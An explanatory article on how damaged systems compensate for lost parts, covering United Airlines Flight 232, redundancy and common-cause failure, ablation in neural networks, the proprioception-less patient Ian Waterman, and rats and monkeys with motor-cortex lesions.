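# Substitute strategies in damaged brains, robots and neural networks, and robustness to the loss of a part

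## What counts as a substitute for a lost part

People, animals, machines and computer programs sometimes lose a part and still do the task it served. A stroke patient learns to dress with one hand. A robot with a broken leg finds a way to limp forward. In most such cases the system uses abilities the damage left intact to reach the same result, or nearly the same, by a different route, without regrowing what it lost. This route is called a substitute strategy, or compensation among clinicians. Neurologists and therapists study it because it bears on what treatment should aim for, and engineers study it because they want machines that keep working when damaged. Researchers also study it in artificial neural networks, where they can remove a piece of a network and watch what the rest does. Which substitute a system finds depends a good deal on what it could do before the loss.

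### United Airlines Flight 232

An aircraft accident illustrates most of the elements. On 19 July 1989, United Airlines Flight 232, a three-engined McDonnell Douglas DC-10, left Denver with 296 people on board. Pilots bank, turn and pitch a DC-10 by moving hinged surfaces on its wings and tail. These surfaces are too large for a person to move against the airflow, so hydraulic pressure moves them. The designers provided three separate hydraulic systems, each with its own fluid, pumps and engine to drive them, and any one system was enough for a safe landing. Having several copies of a part that do the same job is called redundancy.

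About an hour into the flight, a large rotating disk in the tail engine broke apart. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), fragments cut the lines of two hydraulic systems, and the engine's break-up tore away parts of the third, whose pumps were on that engine. All three systems lost their fluid. The aircraft entered a descending right turn and did not respond to the controls. The captain, Al Haynes, reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings slowly came level.

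The two engines under the wings were now the only controls. More thrust on one side swings the nose sideways. Because an airliner's wings sweep back and slope upward, this also makes the aircraft roll, and the roll turns it. Changing the thrust of both engines together makes the aircraft climb or descend, though clumsily. With its tail surfaces frozen, the aircraft keeps returning toward the one speed at which the forces on it balance, in a slow rise and fall called the phugoid that takes about a minute per cycle. The crew had to damp this motion with the same two throttles they used to steer, and a change of thrust took 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect.

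The crew had no procedure for total hydraulic failure because the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline all considered it too remote to need one. The nearest simulator exercise left one hydraulic system working. About thirteen minutes after the engine failed, Dennis Fitch, an off-duty DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger, came to the cockpit and took a throttle in each hand. According to Wikipedia's *United Airlines Flight 232*, Fitch had practised similar failures in a simulator after studying an earlier crash. But the captain, Haynes (1991), told a NASA audience in *The Crash of United Flight 232* that the four pilots had 103 years of flying experience between them but had never practised for this, and that Fitch arrived with no special knowledge to offer. Haynes's account deserves more weight because he was there and was speaking less than two years after the event.

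The skills the pilots did bring were more general. Fitch knew from landings without flaps that engine power would have to control the descent, and United had spent a decade training crews to pool their ideas instead of waiting for the captain's. Some old habits hindered them. Haynes and the co-pilot kept pulling on control columns that no longer worked, which took both of them. To damp the phugoid, they had to add power as the nose dropped and the aircraft sped up, then close the throttles as it slowed towards a stall, the opposite of what pilots do by habit.

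At four in the afternoon the aircraft reached a disused runway at Sioux City, Iowa, flying at about 215 knots and sinking at more than 1,600 feet per minute. A DC-10 normally lands at about 140 knots, sinking at 200 or 300 feet per minute. The flaps that would have allowed a slower approach needed hydraulics. The crew also needed engine thrust to turn the aircraft, and in the cockpit exchange printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Cockpit Transcript Details Last Minutes of DC-10*, Fitch refuses to close the throttles just before impact for that reason. The right wing struck first, and the aircraft broke up and burned. 184 people survived and 112 died, one of them a month later.

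The residual deficit is the loss that remains after a substitute has done all it can. To measure it in this case, the NTSB had DC-10 pilots fly a simulator with the same damage. They could generally control speed, touchdown point, direction, attitude or rate of descent one at a time, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. The agency concluded that training would not have helped, and that crews could fly the damaged aircraft but could not successfully land it on a runway.

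That verdict held for pilots working the throttles by hand. Tucker (1999), in *Touchdown*, a history written for NASA, describes how engineers at the agency's Dryden research centre in California gave the same job to a computer. It measured the aircraft's motion many times a second and responded each time with a tiny change of thrust, far sooner than a pilot could notice that one was needed. The team later landed an F-15 fighter and an MD-11 airliner, controlling them by engine power. Haynes tried the system in a simulator of an older airliner and landed safely on the first attempt. This degree of control had always been possible with the engines, but a crew in an emergency had no time to build the controller needed to use it.

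### Recovery and compensation

People readily say that an injured brain has recovered, but they use the word for both true recovery and compensation. Kolb and Muhammad (2014), in *Harnessing the power of neuroplasticity for intervention*, call this the three-legged cat problem. After a vet amputates a badly injured hind leg, a cat has great trouble moving about, yet over some months it can become surprisingly agile. Kolb and Muhammad say that the cat has compensated but not recovered, because true recovery would require the leg to grow back, and that it would be simple to devise a task that exposed what the cat can no longer do. They worry that a researcher who mistakes compensation for recovery will look in the brain for a repair that never happened.

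*Understanding the Mechanisms of Recovery and/or Compensation following Injury* (Hylin, Kerr and Holden, 2017) distinguishes two standards that researchers use to judge recovery. The first is whether the patient or animal completes the task, such as picking up a cup or getting through a maze. The second is whether they do it as they would have before the injury. The paper cites a study of two stroke patients who succeeded at a reaching task but whose movements were abnormal on close analysis, so they had recovered by the first standard but not the second. Two patients cannot show how common this is, but they do show that a patient can succeed at a task without having regained the original way of doing it.

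Clinicians often have good reason to prefer the end point. A widely used outcome scale counts a return to normal activities as good recovery even if minor deficits remain. Therapists may teach a patient with a paralysed side to rely on the other, or a patient with a poor memory to keep a diary. These measures restore independence but do not reduce the impairment. But in some of the animal experiments that Hylin and colleagues review, practice with the good limb interfered with later training of the bad one.

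Recovery and compensation are harder to tell apart after a stroke than in the cat's case. The cat's leg is either there or missing, but a stroke patient's arm may come to move much as it used to while different tissue controls it. Some researchers call even that compensation, because the original neurons and their connections have not come back. By that strict definition, hardly any adult with brain damage ever recovers, so the term no longer distinguishes one case from another. Other researchers think that training aimed at the impairment itself can bring true recovery. A more useful definition of true recovery is the return of the original way of doing the task. This leaves open which tissue is responsible, and neuroscientists still argue over whether surviving areas take on new functions at all.

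### Copies, alternatives and common causes

The designers of the DC-10 had respectable arithmetic behind them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave a version of it in *Robustness and Recovery*, a one-page chapter of the book *The Society of Mind* (1986). Imagine a machine in which ten parts, in different places, can each perform a given function, and suppose that an accident destroys half of all the machine's parts at random. The function disappears only if all ten of its copies are among the casualties. That is as likely as ten tossed coins all coming up tails:

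(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

The figure applies to each function separately. If a machine with a thousand functions, each in ten copies, lost half its parts, it would still lose about one function on average, which is a small loss for that much damage.

Multiplying the chances in this way assumes that the copies fail independently. Let *p* be the chance that any one copy fails on its own, *n* the number of copies, and *c* the chance of a single event that disables every copy at once. The chance of losing the function is then

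*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ

When *p* is one half, *n* is ten and *c* is zero, the chance of total loss is Minsky's 1 in 1,024. If *c* rises to 1 in 100, that chance becomes about 1 in 91, roughly eleven times as high. Ten more copies lower it only to about 1 in 100, and adding still more barely helps because copies don't reduce *c*.

An event of that sort is a common-cause failure. Haynes recalled that the odds against complete hydraulic failure in a DC-10 were a billion to one, the figure that three independent chances of one in a thousand would give. But the three systems were not fully independent. According to *McDonnell Douglas D-10*, a review by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, they shared no fluid, but their lines ran close together in the cramped tail, within reach of debris from one engine.

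Adding a fourth hydraulic system doesn't help if a single failure can disable all four. In 1985 a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 lost all four of its systems when a bulkhead burst near the tail, where they came together. Its crew also tried to steer with the engines, but the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 520 people. Copies do help when at least one survives. The NTSB lists two wide-body airliners, in 1971 and 1981, that lost three of their four systems and landed safely on the remaining one. After Sioux City, the regulator addressed the common cause by ordering DC-10 operators to fit a valve that shuts off the tail section of one system when its fluid runs low, so that the rest of that system keeps working.

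The NTSB saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems to the airliners of the day. It asked instead for research into backup controls with a different source of power. Such a backup would provide what biologists call degeneracy, which means that structurally different parts can do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. Some tumours resist a drug in this way. The drug blocks one receptor on the cell surface, but other receptors with overlapping functions keep the growth signal going. An aircraft's rudder and engines are also degenerate, since either can turn the aircraft but only the engines can push it forward.

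Parts that differ in structure tend to have different weaknesses, so one cause is less likely to disable them all, though it can still damage several. The disk that cut the hydraulics of Flight 232 also disabled one of the aircraft's three engines. A degenerate part also usually has its own function, which can conflict with its use as a substitute. On that flight, Fitch had to keep the throttles open to steer when landing required closing them.

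### Graceful degradation and neural networks

A system built from copies can keep working until it loses the last one. A DC-10 flies almost normally with two hydraulic systems, can land with one, and is barely controllable with none. Minsky described another arrangement, in which no function has its own location and each part contributes a little to several functions. Destroying a small portion of such a machine impairs many functions slightly but abolishes none. Performance falls gradually as losses mount, which engineers call graceful degradation. Minsky was sure that the brain uses both arrangements, but he reasoned from design and reported no measurements in the chapter.

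Artificial neural networks often spread their functions out this way. A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another by passing them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which is the strength of that connection. It then adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing a negative total with zero, and sends the result on. Developers train the network by running it on many examples, comparing its output with the desired output, and adjusting the weights a little each time to reduce the error. A language model is a large network trained to predict the next piece of a text.

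An ablation removes a component of a network, or replaces its output with zero or another neutral value, to see what changes. Its counterpart in brains is a lesion, which permanently damages or removes part of the brain. Ablations are much easier to experiment with because they can be undone and repeated on an exact copy of the network.

Suppose two units each produce the same value, say 4, with a small independent random error, and the network's output is the sum of half of each. Ablating one unit drops the average output from 4 to 2, even though a duplicate survives, because the duplicate was already in use at half strength. If training continues, the surviving unit's weight can grow from 0.5 to 1, which returns the average output to 4. Checking only the average would miss that the variance of the output has doubled, because the intact network averaged two independent errors and the retrained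 one passes on a single error in full.

Retraining in the example corresponds to plasticity in a brain, where experience keeps changing the connections after an injury. A network with fixed weights can't change in this way, so any compensation has to come immediately from components already in place. Some language models do contain backup components, which have little effect until another component is lost.

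### Five questions for every case

The doubled variance is a hidden deficit, an impairment that routine tests miss and that appears under load, surprise or a second loss. Hylin and colleagues describe patients who live independently after a brain injury and seem recovered, but have "silent" deficits in attention, emotion or fine motor control. To find such deficits, an investigator has to ask about more than the result. The five questions below apply equally to a patient, an animal, a robot or a network, and each can be answered for Flight 232.

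1. Is the result the same? The crew brought the aircraft to a runway, but at a speed and rate of descent that destroyed it.

2. Are the means the same? They were entirely different. Thrust did the work of the rudder, the ailerons and the elevators, and it did so by way of slow side effects that a pilot in normal flight hardly notices.

3. What does the substitute cost under load? Three pilots had their hands full with flying while a fourth handled communications. Cruising flight left time to correct one thing and then another. The landing demanded everything together, and there the method broke down.

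4. Does it survive an unfamiliar disturbance? It never had to. The sky was mostly clear, with one storm cloud that the crew steered around, and Haynes believed that in any turbulence they would not have reached the airport.

5. Does it survive a second loss? Had either wing engine stopped, the crew would have had no pair of engines to balance against each other. The first four questions can miss a weakness of this kind. Minsky pointed out that where a system has several alternative ways to do a job, damage may scarcely show until the reserves are nearly exhausted, so a patient or a machine that performs well after one injury may be relying on the last alternative it has.

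## A man who moves by sight after losing his sense of body position

Ian Waterman, known in the scientific literature as IW, has relied on sight to move since he was 19. He was a butcher's assistant when he fell ill with what he took for flu. He went out to mow the lawn and could not keep up with a slow mower, and the next morning he fell out of bed. In the Radiolab radio programme *The Butcher's Assistant* (2010), he recalls waking with a hand on his face and not realising it was his own. Researchers think that his immune system, responding to an infection, destroyed the large nerve fibres that carry touch and proprioception from the body below the neck. Proprioception is the sense of where the limbs are and how they are moving, and it works without looking. The thinner fibres that carry pain and temperature survived, as did the motor nerves that carry commands to the muscles.

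### Moving without feedback

IW's muscles still contracted on command, but his brain received almost no information about the result. A command to bend the wrist by 25 degrees moves it to the right place only if it starts where the brain assumes it is. Proprioception normally provides this starting position, registers errors during the movement and drives the reflexes that resist an unexpected stretch. Without it, the error from one movement carries over into the next. Balance also suffers, because raising an arm shifts the body's weight and the trunk has to counter the shift. Pouw, Harrison and Dixon (2022) report in *The importance of visual control and biomechanics* that any movement put IW at risk of falling in the early days.

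He began to regain control in a hospital bed by working out how to sit up. He told Radiolab that he first looked to see where each part of his body was. Then he tucked his chin onto his chest, moved his arms forward, tightened his stomach and back muscles, and curled upright. He was so pleased that he nearly fell out of bed. Therapists gave him paper clips to link together and take apart, which he found maddening but useful. He spent 17 months in rehabilitation and took several years to teach himself to stand, walk and grasp. Torres, Cole and Poizner (2014) report in *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* that he watches the limb, imagines where it should be, and deliberately plans each action, including sitting still.

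About 12 years after the illness, IW walked into the clinic of Jonathan Cole, a neurophysiologist who has worked with him ever since. In *Movement without touch* (Oxford University Press, 2016), Cole writes that he could scarcely believe a man with this loss had walked in and was sitting there calmly. Tests confirmed the loss, and IW could hardly make any purposeful movements when Cole stopped him from seeing. He was therefore walking by compensating for the loss, since neither the nerve fibres nor automatic movement had come back.

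### Wrist movements without sight

IW keeps some control even over a hand he cannot see. Miall, Haggard and Cole (2017), in *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man*, tested this control when he was in his forties. They strapped his left forearm into a support, hid it under a board, and gave him a lightweight handle that turned with his wrist. He swung the wrist back and forth between two lights. He could adjust the size of the swing only roughly. When the lights were 30, 45 and 60 degrees apart, his swings averaged 46, 44 and 80 degrees.

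The researchers next turned his wrist to a random angle, which he could neither see nor feel, and asked him to bring it to a light 25 degrees to one side of centre. His average error was 5.14 degrees, close to the 4.8 degrees that another team had measured in people with normal proprioception on a very similar task. If he could only command a movement of a certain size, a wrist that started 10 degrees from where he supposed would also have finished 10 degrees off. IW could not explain how he had done it, but on many trials his wrist went to a central position first and then to the target. This suggests that he commanded his wrist to the centre so that he knew where it was, then made a movement of the right size to reach the light.

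The following day the researchers told him to go to the target in one direct movement. His average error rose to 8.58 degrees and the spread of his errors nearly tripled. The targets had also changed, so the instruction may not account for the whole difference. Later tests, with long runs of unseen movements, suggested that he could reach three positions fairly well from any starting point. These were with the wrist bent, extended and in the centre. He reached the two outer positions by contracting one set of muscles strongly while the opposing set stayed inactive. A steady pull brings a joint to much the same angle wherever it begins, so he did not need to know where his wrist started. At other angles, errors in his starting position tended to persist, as they would if he were commanding a movement of a certain size.

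### What the substitute costs

Ingram, van Donkelaar and Cole (2000), in *The role of proprioception and attention in a visuomotor adaptation task*, measured how far IW's control depends on attention. He and a group of healthy volunteers straightened the elbow to reach a visual target, and a cursor showed them where each movement had ended. They then repeated the task while counting backwards. Counting changed the volunteers' accuracy by less than 10 per cent and IW's by more than 60 per cent. The researchers also changed how far the cursor moved for a given arm movement, so everyone had to adapt. IW could learn the new scale, but counting severely impaired his learning.

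Practice has not made his movements fully automatic. In *The role of somatosensation in automatic visuo-motor control*, Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues (2021) asked IW, then 66, to write while repeating an audiobook aloud. Healthy people of his age wrote faster under this load, as people often do when distracted from a well-learned skill. IW wrote more slowly, and his letters overlapped and drifted off the line. The results for drawing were less clear. While repeating the audiobook, he drew squares and stars at about the same speed and at least as consistently, and only his circles slowed down. The researchers did not score how well he repeated the audiobook, so he may have maintained his drawing by paying less attention to the repetition.

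Outside the laboratory, distraction can make IW lose his footing. Cole told Radiolab that he first saw IW stumble in Oxford, when a passing young woman distracted him. IW says that birdsong or a snatch of music can have the same effect. A head cold sends him to bed, because he cannot move if he cannot concentrate. He leaves the lights on at night because he falls over if they go out. A power cut deprives him of sight as well as body position sense, and none of his remaining senses is precise enough to take over. Cole judged him as vulnerable after 40 years as he had ever been. IW walked unaided for much of that time but later began using a wheelchair, partly because of a back problem and partly because standing took so much mental effort (Renault, Auvray and colleagues, 2018, *Does Proprioception Influence Human Spatial Cognition?*).

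### Imagined movements and gestures

Torres and colleagues call what IW imagines before he moves motor imagery, a term that usually means rehearsing a movement as if from inside the body. His version may be closer to watching a picture. In *The Effect of Chronic Deafferentation on Mental Imagery*, ter Horst, Cole and colleagues (2012) showed rotated pictures of hands and letters to IW and 30 healthy people, half of them left-handed like him. They had to say whether each hand was left or right, and whether each letter was normal or mirror-reversed. People tend to judge a pictured hand by imagining their own hand turning to match it, so they take longer when the position would be awkward to adopt. Both control groups showed this delay. IW did not, yet he was as fast overall and more accurate. He described laying a letter on an imaginary disc and turning it upright.

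The team concluded that his motor imagery had weakened and his visual imagery had grown stronger. The claim about motor imagery rests mainly on the missing delay. IW also took no longer when he held his own hands in a different position, but neither did the left-handed controls, so that result does not set him apart. Nobody tested his visual imagery before he was 19, so it may always have been good.

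Gesture once seemed to be an exception to IW's need for sight. In 1998 and 2002 the gesture researcher David McNeill and colleagues filmed him retelling a cartoon, sometimes with a screen under his chin that hid his hands. His gestures matched his words even when the screen was there. McNeill inferred that the brain links thought, language and the hands in a way that is distinct from its control of other actions. But IW said gesturing was harder when he couldn't see.

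Pouw and colleagues used body-tracking software to reanalyse the films, and compared the moment each gesture reached its top speed with the nearest peak in the pitch of IW's voice. The timing was more variable when the screen hid his hands. His gestures were also more forceful then, and their moments of greatest force lined up more closely with the emphasis in his speech. A vigorous arm movement jolts the chest and head, and IW can still feel his head move. In *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*, Miall, Kitchen and colleagues (2018) found that healthy people could judge from head motion which way a robot was pushing an arm, about as well as IW and two other patients could judge it without sight. The two studies weaken the case for a separate gesture system. They show that IW had feedback available behind the screen, though not that he relied on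 it.

### Other people without position sense

IW had walked normally for most of his 19 years and may have rebuilt his walking from what he already knew, but past experience does not seem to be enough for recovery. Two women known as GL and WL had walked for longer. Both were 31 when they lost the same class of nerve fibres, and neither walked unaided again. GL gave up because walking demanded too much of her, and a wheelchair left her free to lead a nearly normal family life. Her outcome reflects her decision that walking was not worth the effort, as well as a limit on what she could do. She reaches for things accurately when she can use sight.

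Long experience of walking was therefore not enough. IW was younger than either woman at the time of the loss, and he kept the sensation in his neck muscles, which GL did not. He may also have had better spatial imagery to rely on, which would help someone who has to picture every movement. When Renault and colleagues read out descriptions of a zoo and a shopping centre and then tested people's memory of the layout, IW made fewer errors than healthy volunteers and GL made more. GL, but not IW, also did worse than the volunteers at mentally fitting shapes together. But IW and GL differ in age, sex, extent of loss and way of life, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

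Experience of normal movement does not seem necessary either. Mutations in the PIEZO2 gene can leave people without proprioception from birth. KQED's *How A 'Sixth Sense' Helps Simone Biles Fly* describes two such patients. The older, a college student, learned to walk quite well but collapses if she can't see. The younger, a girl of about ten, can take only a few steps. A case report in the Portuguese Society of Human Genetics' *Proceedings of the 23rd Annual Meeting* describes a 23-year-old who walks without support, though unsteadily, with her eyes open.

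These patients are an imperfect comparison with IW. According to *“Sixth sense” may be more than just a feeling* (2016), a news release from the US National Institutes of Health, the first two also have curved spines and deformed hips and feet, which alone could hinder walking. But they have kept a sense of gentle pressure, which he lacks. *Innocuous pressure sensation requires A-type afferents but not functional ΡΙΕΖΟ2 channels* reports that seven people with the PIEZO2 disorder felt pressure on the leg about as well as healthy people, while patients with IW's kind of nerve damage could not feel gentle pressure. Feeling pressure under the feet might help a person to stand.

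Kim, called KS in some papers, was born unable to feel anything on the surface of her body, including pain and temperature. Mason, Reder and colleagues (2024) report in *Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development* that she does not stand or walk independently. Aides dress and bathe her, and she feeds herself with the help of a mirror and a special spoon. Yet her substitute works better than IW's in one respect. In the audiobook experiment, she wrote her name and signature faster under the extra load, as healthy people tend to do with a practised skill.

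The same researchers had IW and Kim trace shapes that they could see only in a mirror. IW finished most of the shapes faster than healthy people of his age. Kim was slower than her own control group on the complicated shapes and made more errors on all of them. After ten minutes of practice, her average time on the three hardest shapes fell to 38 per cent of its initial value. IW's stayed at 98 per cent, though he became more accurate. Miall and colleagues suggest that sight guides Kim's movements automatically, as proprioception does in other people, so a mirror disrupts her control until she recalibrates it. They suggest that a mirror disturbs IW less because he came to depend on sight as an adult and guides his movements consciously. If they are right, a person's history affects both which substitute develops and how well it works.

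Cole told Radiolab in 2010 that he knew of about six people in the world with a loss like IW's. These cases are too few and too varied to show how often people with such a loss would learn to walk again. For instance, IW, GL and WL all learned to compensate when a robot pushed the hand sideways, but they learned and forgot at widely different rates.

IW and GL, the best-known cases, have taken part in reaching experiments for more than two decades, and Miall and colleagues think the two probably perform far better than someone who has just lost the sense. WL, who was new to such work, was the least steady of the three. No one has run these experiments soon after the loss, when patients have too little control to attempt them, and a patient who never regained useful movement would be less likely to reach a laboratory. As of 2021, neither IW nor Kim had had a functional brain scan, so the evidence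 about how they manage comes from their behaviour and their own accounts.

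## Rats and monkeys that lose motor cortex

Researchers met Ian Waterman only after his illness, so they cannot compare his movements before and after it. In animals, they can film the same movement before and after a lesion, and choose which part of the brain to damage. Many have chosen the motor cortex, the region of the brain's outer layer where a weak electric current makes muscles contract. People who lose it on one side usually have lasting weakness or paralysis on the other side of the body. Rats can lose it on both sides and still make most of their movements, including some that took weeks to learn.

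### The timed lever task

Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, taught rats a skill that required exact timing but no delicate use of the paws. A rat earned water by pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The researchers first rewarded a wide range of waits, then narrowed the range as the rat improved. According to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), learning took 10,000 to 15,000 trials. Each rat developed its own routine to fill the wait, such as scratching the wall or making a motion like a DJ spinning a record. With practice, the rat repeated its routine almost exactly on every trial.

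The team then destroyed the motor cortex on both sides. On the first day back in training, the rats performed the same routines as before. In lecture slides titled *neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution*, the head of the laboratory, Bence Ölveczky (2015), reports that the lesions significantly affected only one of 11 rats. A rat that was compensating would probably have filled the 700 milliseconds in a new way. These rats achieved the same result with the same movements, including the odd details, so they had no deficit to recover from on this task.

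Another 11 rats lost their motor cortex before training began. They pressed the lever much as intact beginners do, but the timing of their presses stayed erratic. They never learned the task, even after months of training.

Kawai and colleagues concluded that the motor cortex helps deeper circuits learn the routine, and that those circuits can then produce it alone. The motor cortex may become unnecessary gradually. In *Long-term training of motor skills reorganizes motor circuits*, researchers trained mice on a forelimb task for months and switched off the motor cortex at different stages. This impaired the movements early and midway through training, but not late.

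### Where the surviving skill resides

The striatum, a large group of neurons beneath the cortex, is the most likely place for the surviving skill. It receives most of the input to the basal ganglia, a set of structures that influence movement partly through the brainstem. Dhawale, Wolff and Ko (2021), in *The basal ganglia control the detailed kinematics of learned motor skills*, found that rats need this circuit to produce the detailed movements of a learned routine. The outer part of the striatum receives signals from the motor cortex and from the thalamus, a relay near the middle of the brain. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, used the lever task to find out what each input contributes.

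The researchers began with untrained rats. To pass, a rat had to bring its average wait within 10 per cent of 700 milliseconds, with a standard deviation below a quarter of the average. Control rats needed 18,620 trials on average. No rat with a lesion in the outer striatum passed within 30,000 trials, and some still had not passed after more than 60,000. Rats also failed when the researchers silenced about half of the motor-cortex neurons that send signals to the outer striatum.

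Silencing those same motor-cortex neurons in trained rats made no difference, but silencing the thalamic neurons that send signals to the outer striatum destroyed the skill. The rats still pressed for water, but they lost their individual routines and fell back on simple, repeated presses that looked much alike from rat to rat. Further training did not bring the skill back.

Wolff and colleagues also injected trained rats with ZIP, a compound that reverses the strengthening of connections between neurons. Injections into the outer striatum returned the rats to roughly a beginner's performance, and they needed about 25,000 trials to relearn the task, whereas injections into the motor cortex had no lasting effect. The skill therefore seems to be stored at least partly in the connections of the outer striatum, probably including those from the thalamus. Other sites may contribute, because the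 silenced neurons also have branches elsewhere, and researchers are still working out how ZIP acts. But if the striatum was already producing the routine before the motor cortex was lost, no other brain area had to take over afterwards.

### Skills that stay dependent on motor cortex

A skill can still depend on the motor cortex after long practice. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) trained rats to press three levers in a set order. Six rats practised a single order until it was automatic. After a motor-cortex lesion, five of them regained their earlier success rate within days. The sixth, which had reached the levers with an unusually contorted posture, did not.

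Seven other rats learned to press the levers in whatever order a series of lights indicated. After the lesion, their success rate fell to about the one in 12 expected from guessing, and a month of further training did not restore it. They could still press a single lever without difficulty. These seven had also practised one fixed order in separate sessions. They lost that too, although before the lesion they had performed it about as quickly and accurately as the rats that practised nothing else.

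Mizes and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the deeper circuits can determine the next movement from the one just made. The circuits can do this when a press on the left lever always leads to a press on the right. If the lights sometimes indicate the centre lever instead, the circuits also need information about the lights, which reaches them through the motor cortex. A small neural network that the team built on this principle showed the same pattern of losses when they silenced its cortical part. This shows that the explanation can work, though a brain could produce the same pattern in another way.

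Lesions of the outer striatum have nearly the opposite effect. In *Dissociating the contributions of sensorimotor striatum*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2023) found that these lesions disrupt automatic sequences, but rats can still follow the lights, though more slowly and less consistently. Two rats can therefore perform a sequence equally well but lose it after different injuries, depending on what else they have practised.

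### An obstacle course with collapsing steps

The lever tasks repeat the same conditions thousands of times. Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023), in *A robust role for motor cortex*, suspected that such tests miss situations in which a rat needs its motor cortex. They compared 11 rats that had lesions in the forelimb areas on both sides with 11 controls. Five controls had sham surgery and six had none. The lesions varied widely in size, and the researchers classed five as large and six as small. All the operated rats had at least four weeks to recover.

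The rats crossed a 48-centimetre row of eight narrow metal steps to collect water at either end. An infrared camera filmed them in the dark. A motorised brake could hold each step firm or let it rotate under the rat's weight. The motors ran through a random series of positions before every trial so that the rats could not tell from the noise which steps were loose. The researchers measured crossing times, slips, speed and posture, and classified how each rat responded the first time a step gave way.

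All the steps were firm for the first four sessions after a habituation session. At first, both groups felt for each step with their whiskers and placed one forepaw beside the other. Within a few trials they stepped past the planted paw, and within days they crossed quickly and smoothly. Later the researchers loosened some of the steps, and both groups learned to cross those too. The rats either lowered their bodies and slowed down as they approached the loose steps or jumped over them, and lighter rats tended to jump.

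In some sessions, the steps changed at random between firm and loose. After two trials with loose steps, rats held their noses lower and further back as they began the next trial, as if expecting the steps to move. Rats with lesions made the same adjustment, so they could evidently learn from recent trials and prepare for a likely problem without an intact motor cortex.

When a step first gave way, most controls either stopped to investigate it with their whiskers and paws or quickly adjusted their movements and carried on. Most rats with lesions simply stopped, some for several seconds.

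| Measure | 11 control rats | 11 rats with lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Average crossing time, last session of initial training on firm steps | 4.64 s | 4.39 s |
| Average slips per crossing, same session | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Average crossing time, sixth session with loose steps | 4.37 s | 3.57 s |
| Rats whose main response to the first collapse was to halt | 1 | 8 |

Only the difference in halting was statistically significant. Average crossing times did not differ significantly between the groups, even in the first session with loose steps, so an experimenter who looked only at averages would have missed the deficit. Further testing under the same conditions would not have exposed it either, because repetition gave the rats time to learn what to do.

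The researchers tested five more rats with larger lesions that extended beyond the forelimb areas. These rats slipped more often with their hind paws but learned to cross as quickly as the others. When the steps first gave way, two of them kept walking for several trials without appearing to notice. Two halted, and one fell and hit its snout on the steps.

In three rats with intact brains, electrodes over the motor cortex recorded a large response that peaked about 70 milliseconds after a paw landed on an unexpectedly loose step. The rats did not visibly react until more than 100 milliseconds had passed. The cortical response therefore came early enough to help produce the reaction, but its timing alone cannot show that it did.

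A rat can experience its first collapse only once, so the main result rests on one event per animal. A rat might also halt either because it cannot respond quickly or because it is more cautious, and the halting alone is not enough to tell which. Lopes and colleagues call their results insufficient for a final conclusion, but recordings in mice fit their interpretation. Dragoi, Loschinskey and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic engagement of the motor cortex in controlling movement*, found that the motor cortex stays engaged while the result of a movement is uncertain and quickly becomes less involved once the result is predictable.

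Tests of ability can also miss a loss of initiative. In *Volitional and forced running ability in mice lacking intact primary motor cortex*, Abo, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) removed the motor cortex on both sides from mice that had trained on a running wheel. Three days later, these mice ran on a fast treadmill for about as long as mice that had undergone a sham operation. But when running was voluntary, the mice without motor cortex took an average of 7.0 days to return to half their maximum daily distance, compared with 3.9 days for the sham group. Their voluntary running returned to its earlier level in about two weeks.

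### Why the lesion disables primates more

The difference between species caused a public dispute in 1881, which Lopes and colleagues recount. At a medical congress in London, the physiologist Friedrich Goltz presented a dog that could walk and avoid obstacles after large lesions of the cortex. The neurologist David Ferrier presented a monkey that was paralysed on one side of its body, much like a human stroke patient, after a small lesion of the motor cortex on the opposite side. The audience sided with Ferrier, partly because an examination of the two brains showed that Goltz's lesions were smaller than he had thought. But later experiments confirmed that dogs, cats and rats keep most of their movements after such damage.

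Much of the explanation probably lies in the corticospinal tract, a bundle of nerve fibres that runs from the cortex to the spinal cord. In monkeys and humans, some of these fibres connect directly to the motor neurons that drive the hand muscles. In rats and cats, the fibres mainly reach motor neurons indirectly, through other neurons in the spinal cord. Raccoons, which are also skilled with their paws, have direct connections. Humans may be at a further disadvantage because a brainstem pathway that seems to help other mammals compensate for the loss of the corticospinal tract is much reduced in people.

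In monkeys, the tract's direct connections add speed, agility and fine control of the fingers. When Donald Lawrence and Henricus Kuypers cut the tract on both sides in the 1960s, the monkeys kept most of their movements but were slower and less agile. They could hardly pinch a morsel of food between finger and thumb, and instead clasped it more crudely with the hand.

Rats also have lasting trouble turning the wrist and separating the digits to grasp food after a motor-cortex lesion. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* (2015) reports that mice need the cortex for a learned reach-and-grasp movement. However, that experiment silenced the cortex temporarily, which can disturb brain areas that would readjust after a permanent lesion. Ölveczky's lever tasks are designed to avoid such fine movements, so a rat can do well on them despite a deficit that would matter far more to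 an animal that depends on its hands.

Monkeys can regain much of this lost control. In *Neuroplasticity and Recovery in M1 Lesion Monkeys*, ten monkeys with motor-cortex lesions could at first retrieve no food pellets with the affected hand, but partly recovered after a few weeks. Pellet counts do not show which grip the monkeys used.

### Macaques that change grips

Izawa, Higo and Murata (2022), in *Accounting for the valley of recovery during post-stroke rehabilitation training*, reanalysed videos of two macaques, R and N, with lesions in the hand area of the motor cortex. The monkeys had learned to take pellets from small wells by pinching them between the tips of the thumb and index finger (the precision grip). After the lesion, they often used a substitute, pressing the pellet with the index finger against the back of a motionless thumb. With training they eventually regained the precision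 grip, which counts as true recovery.

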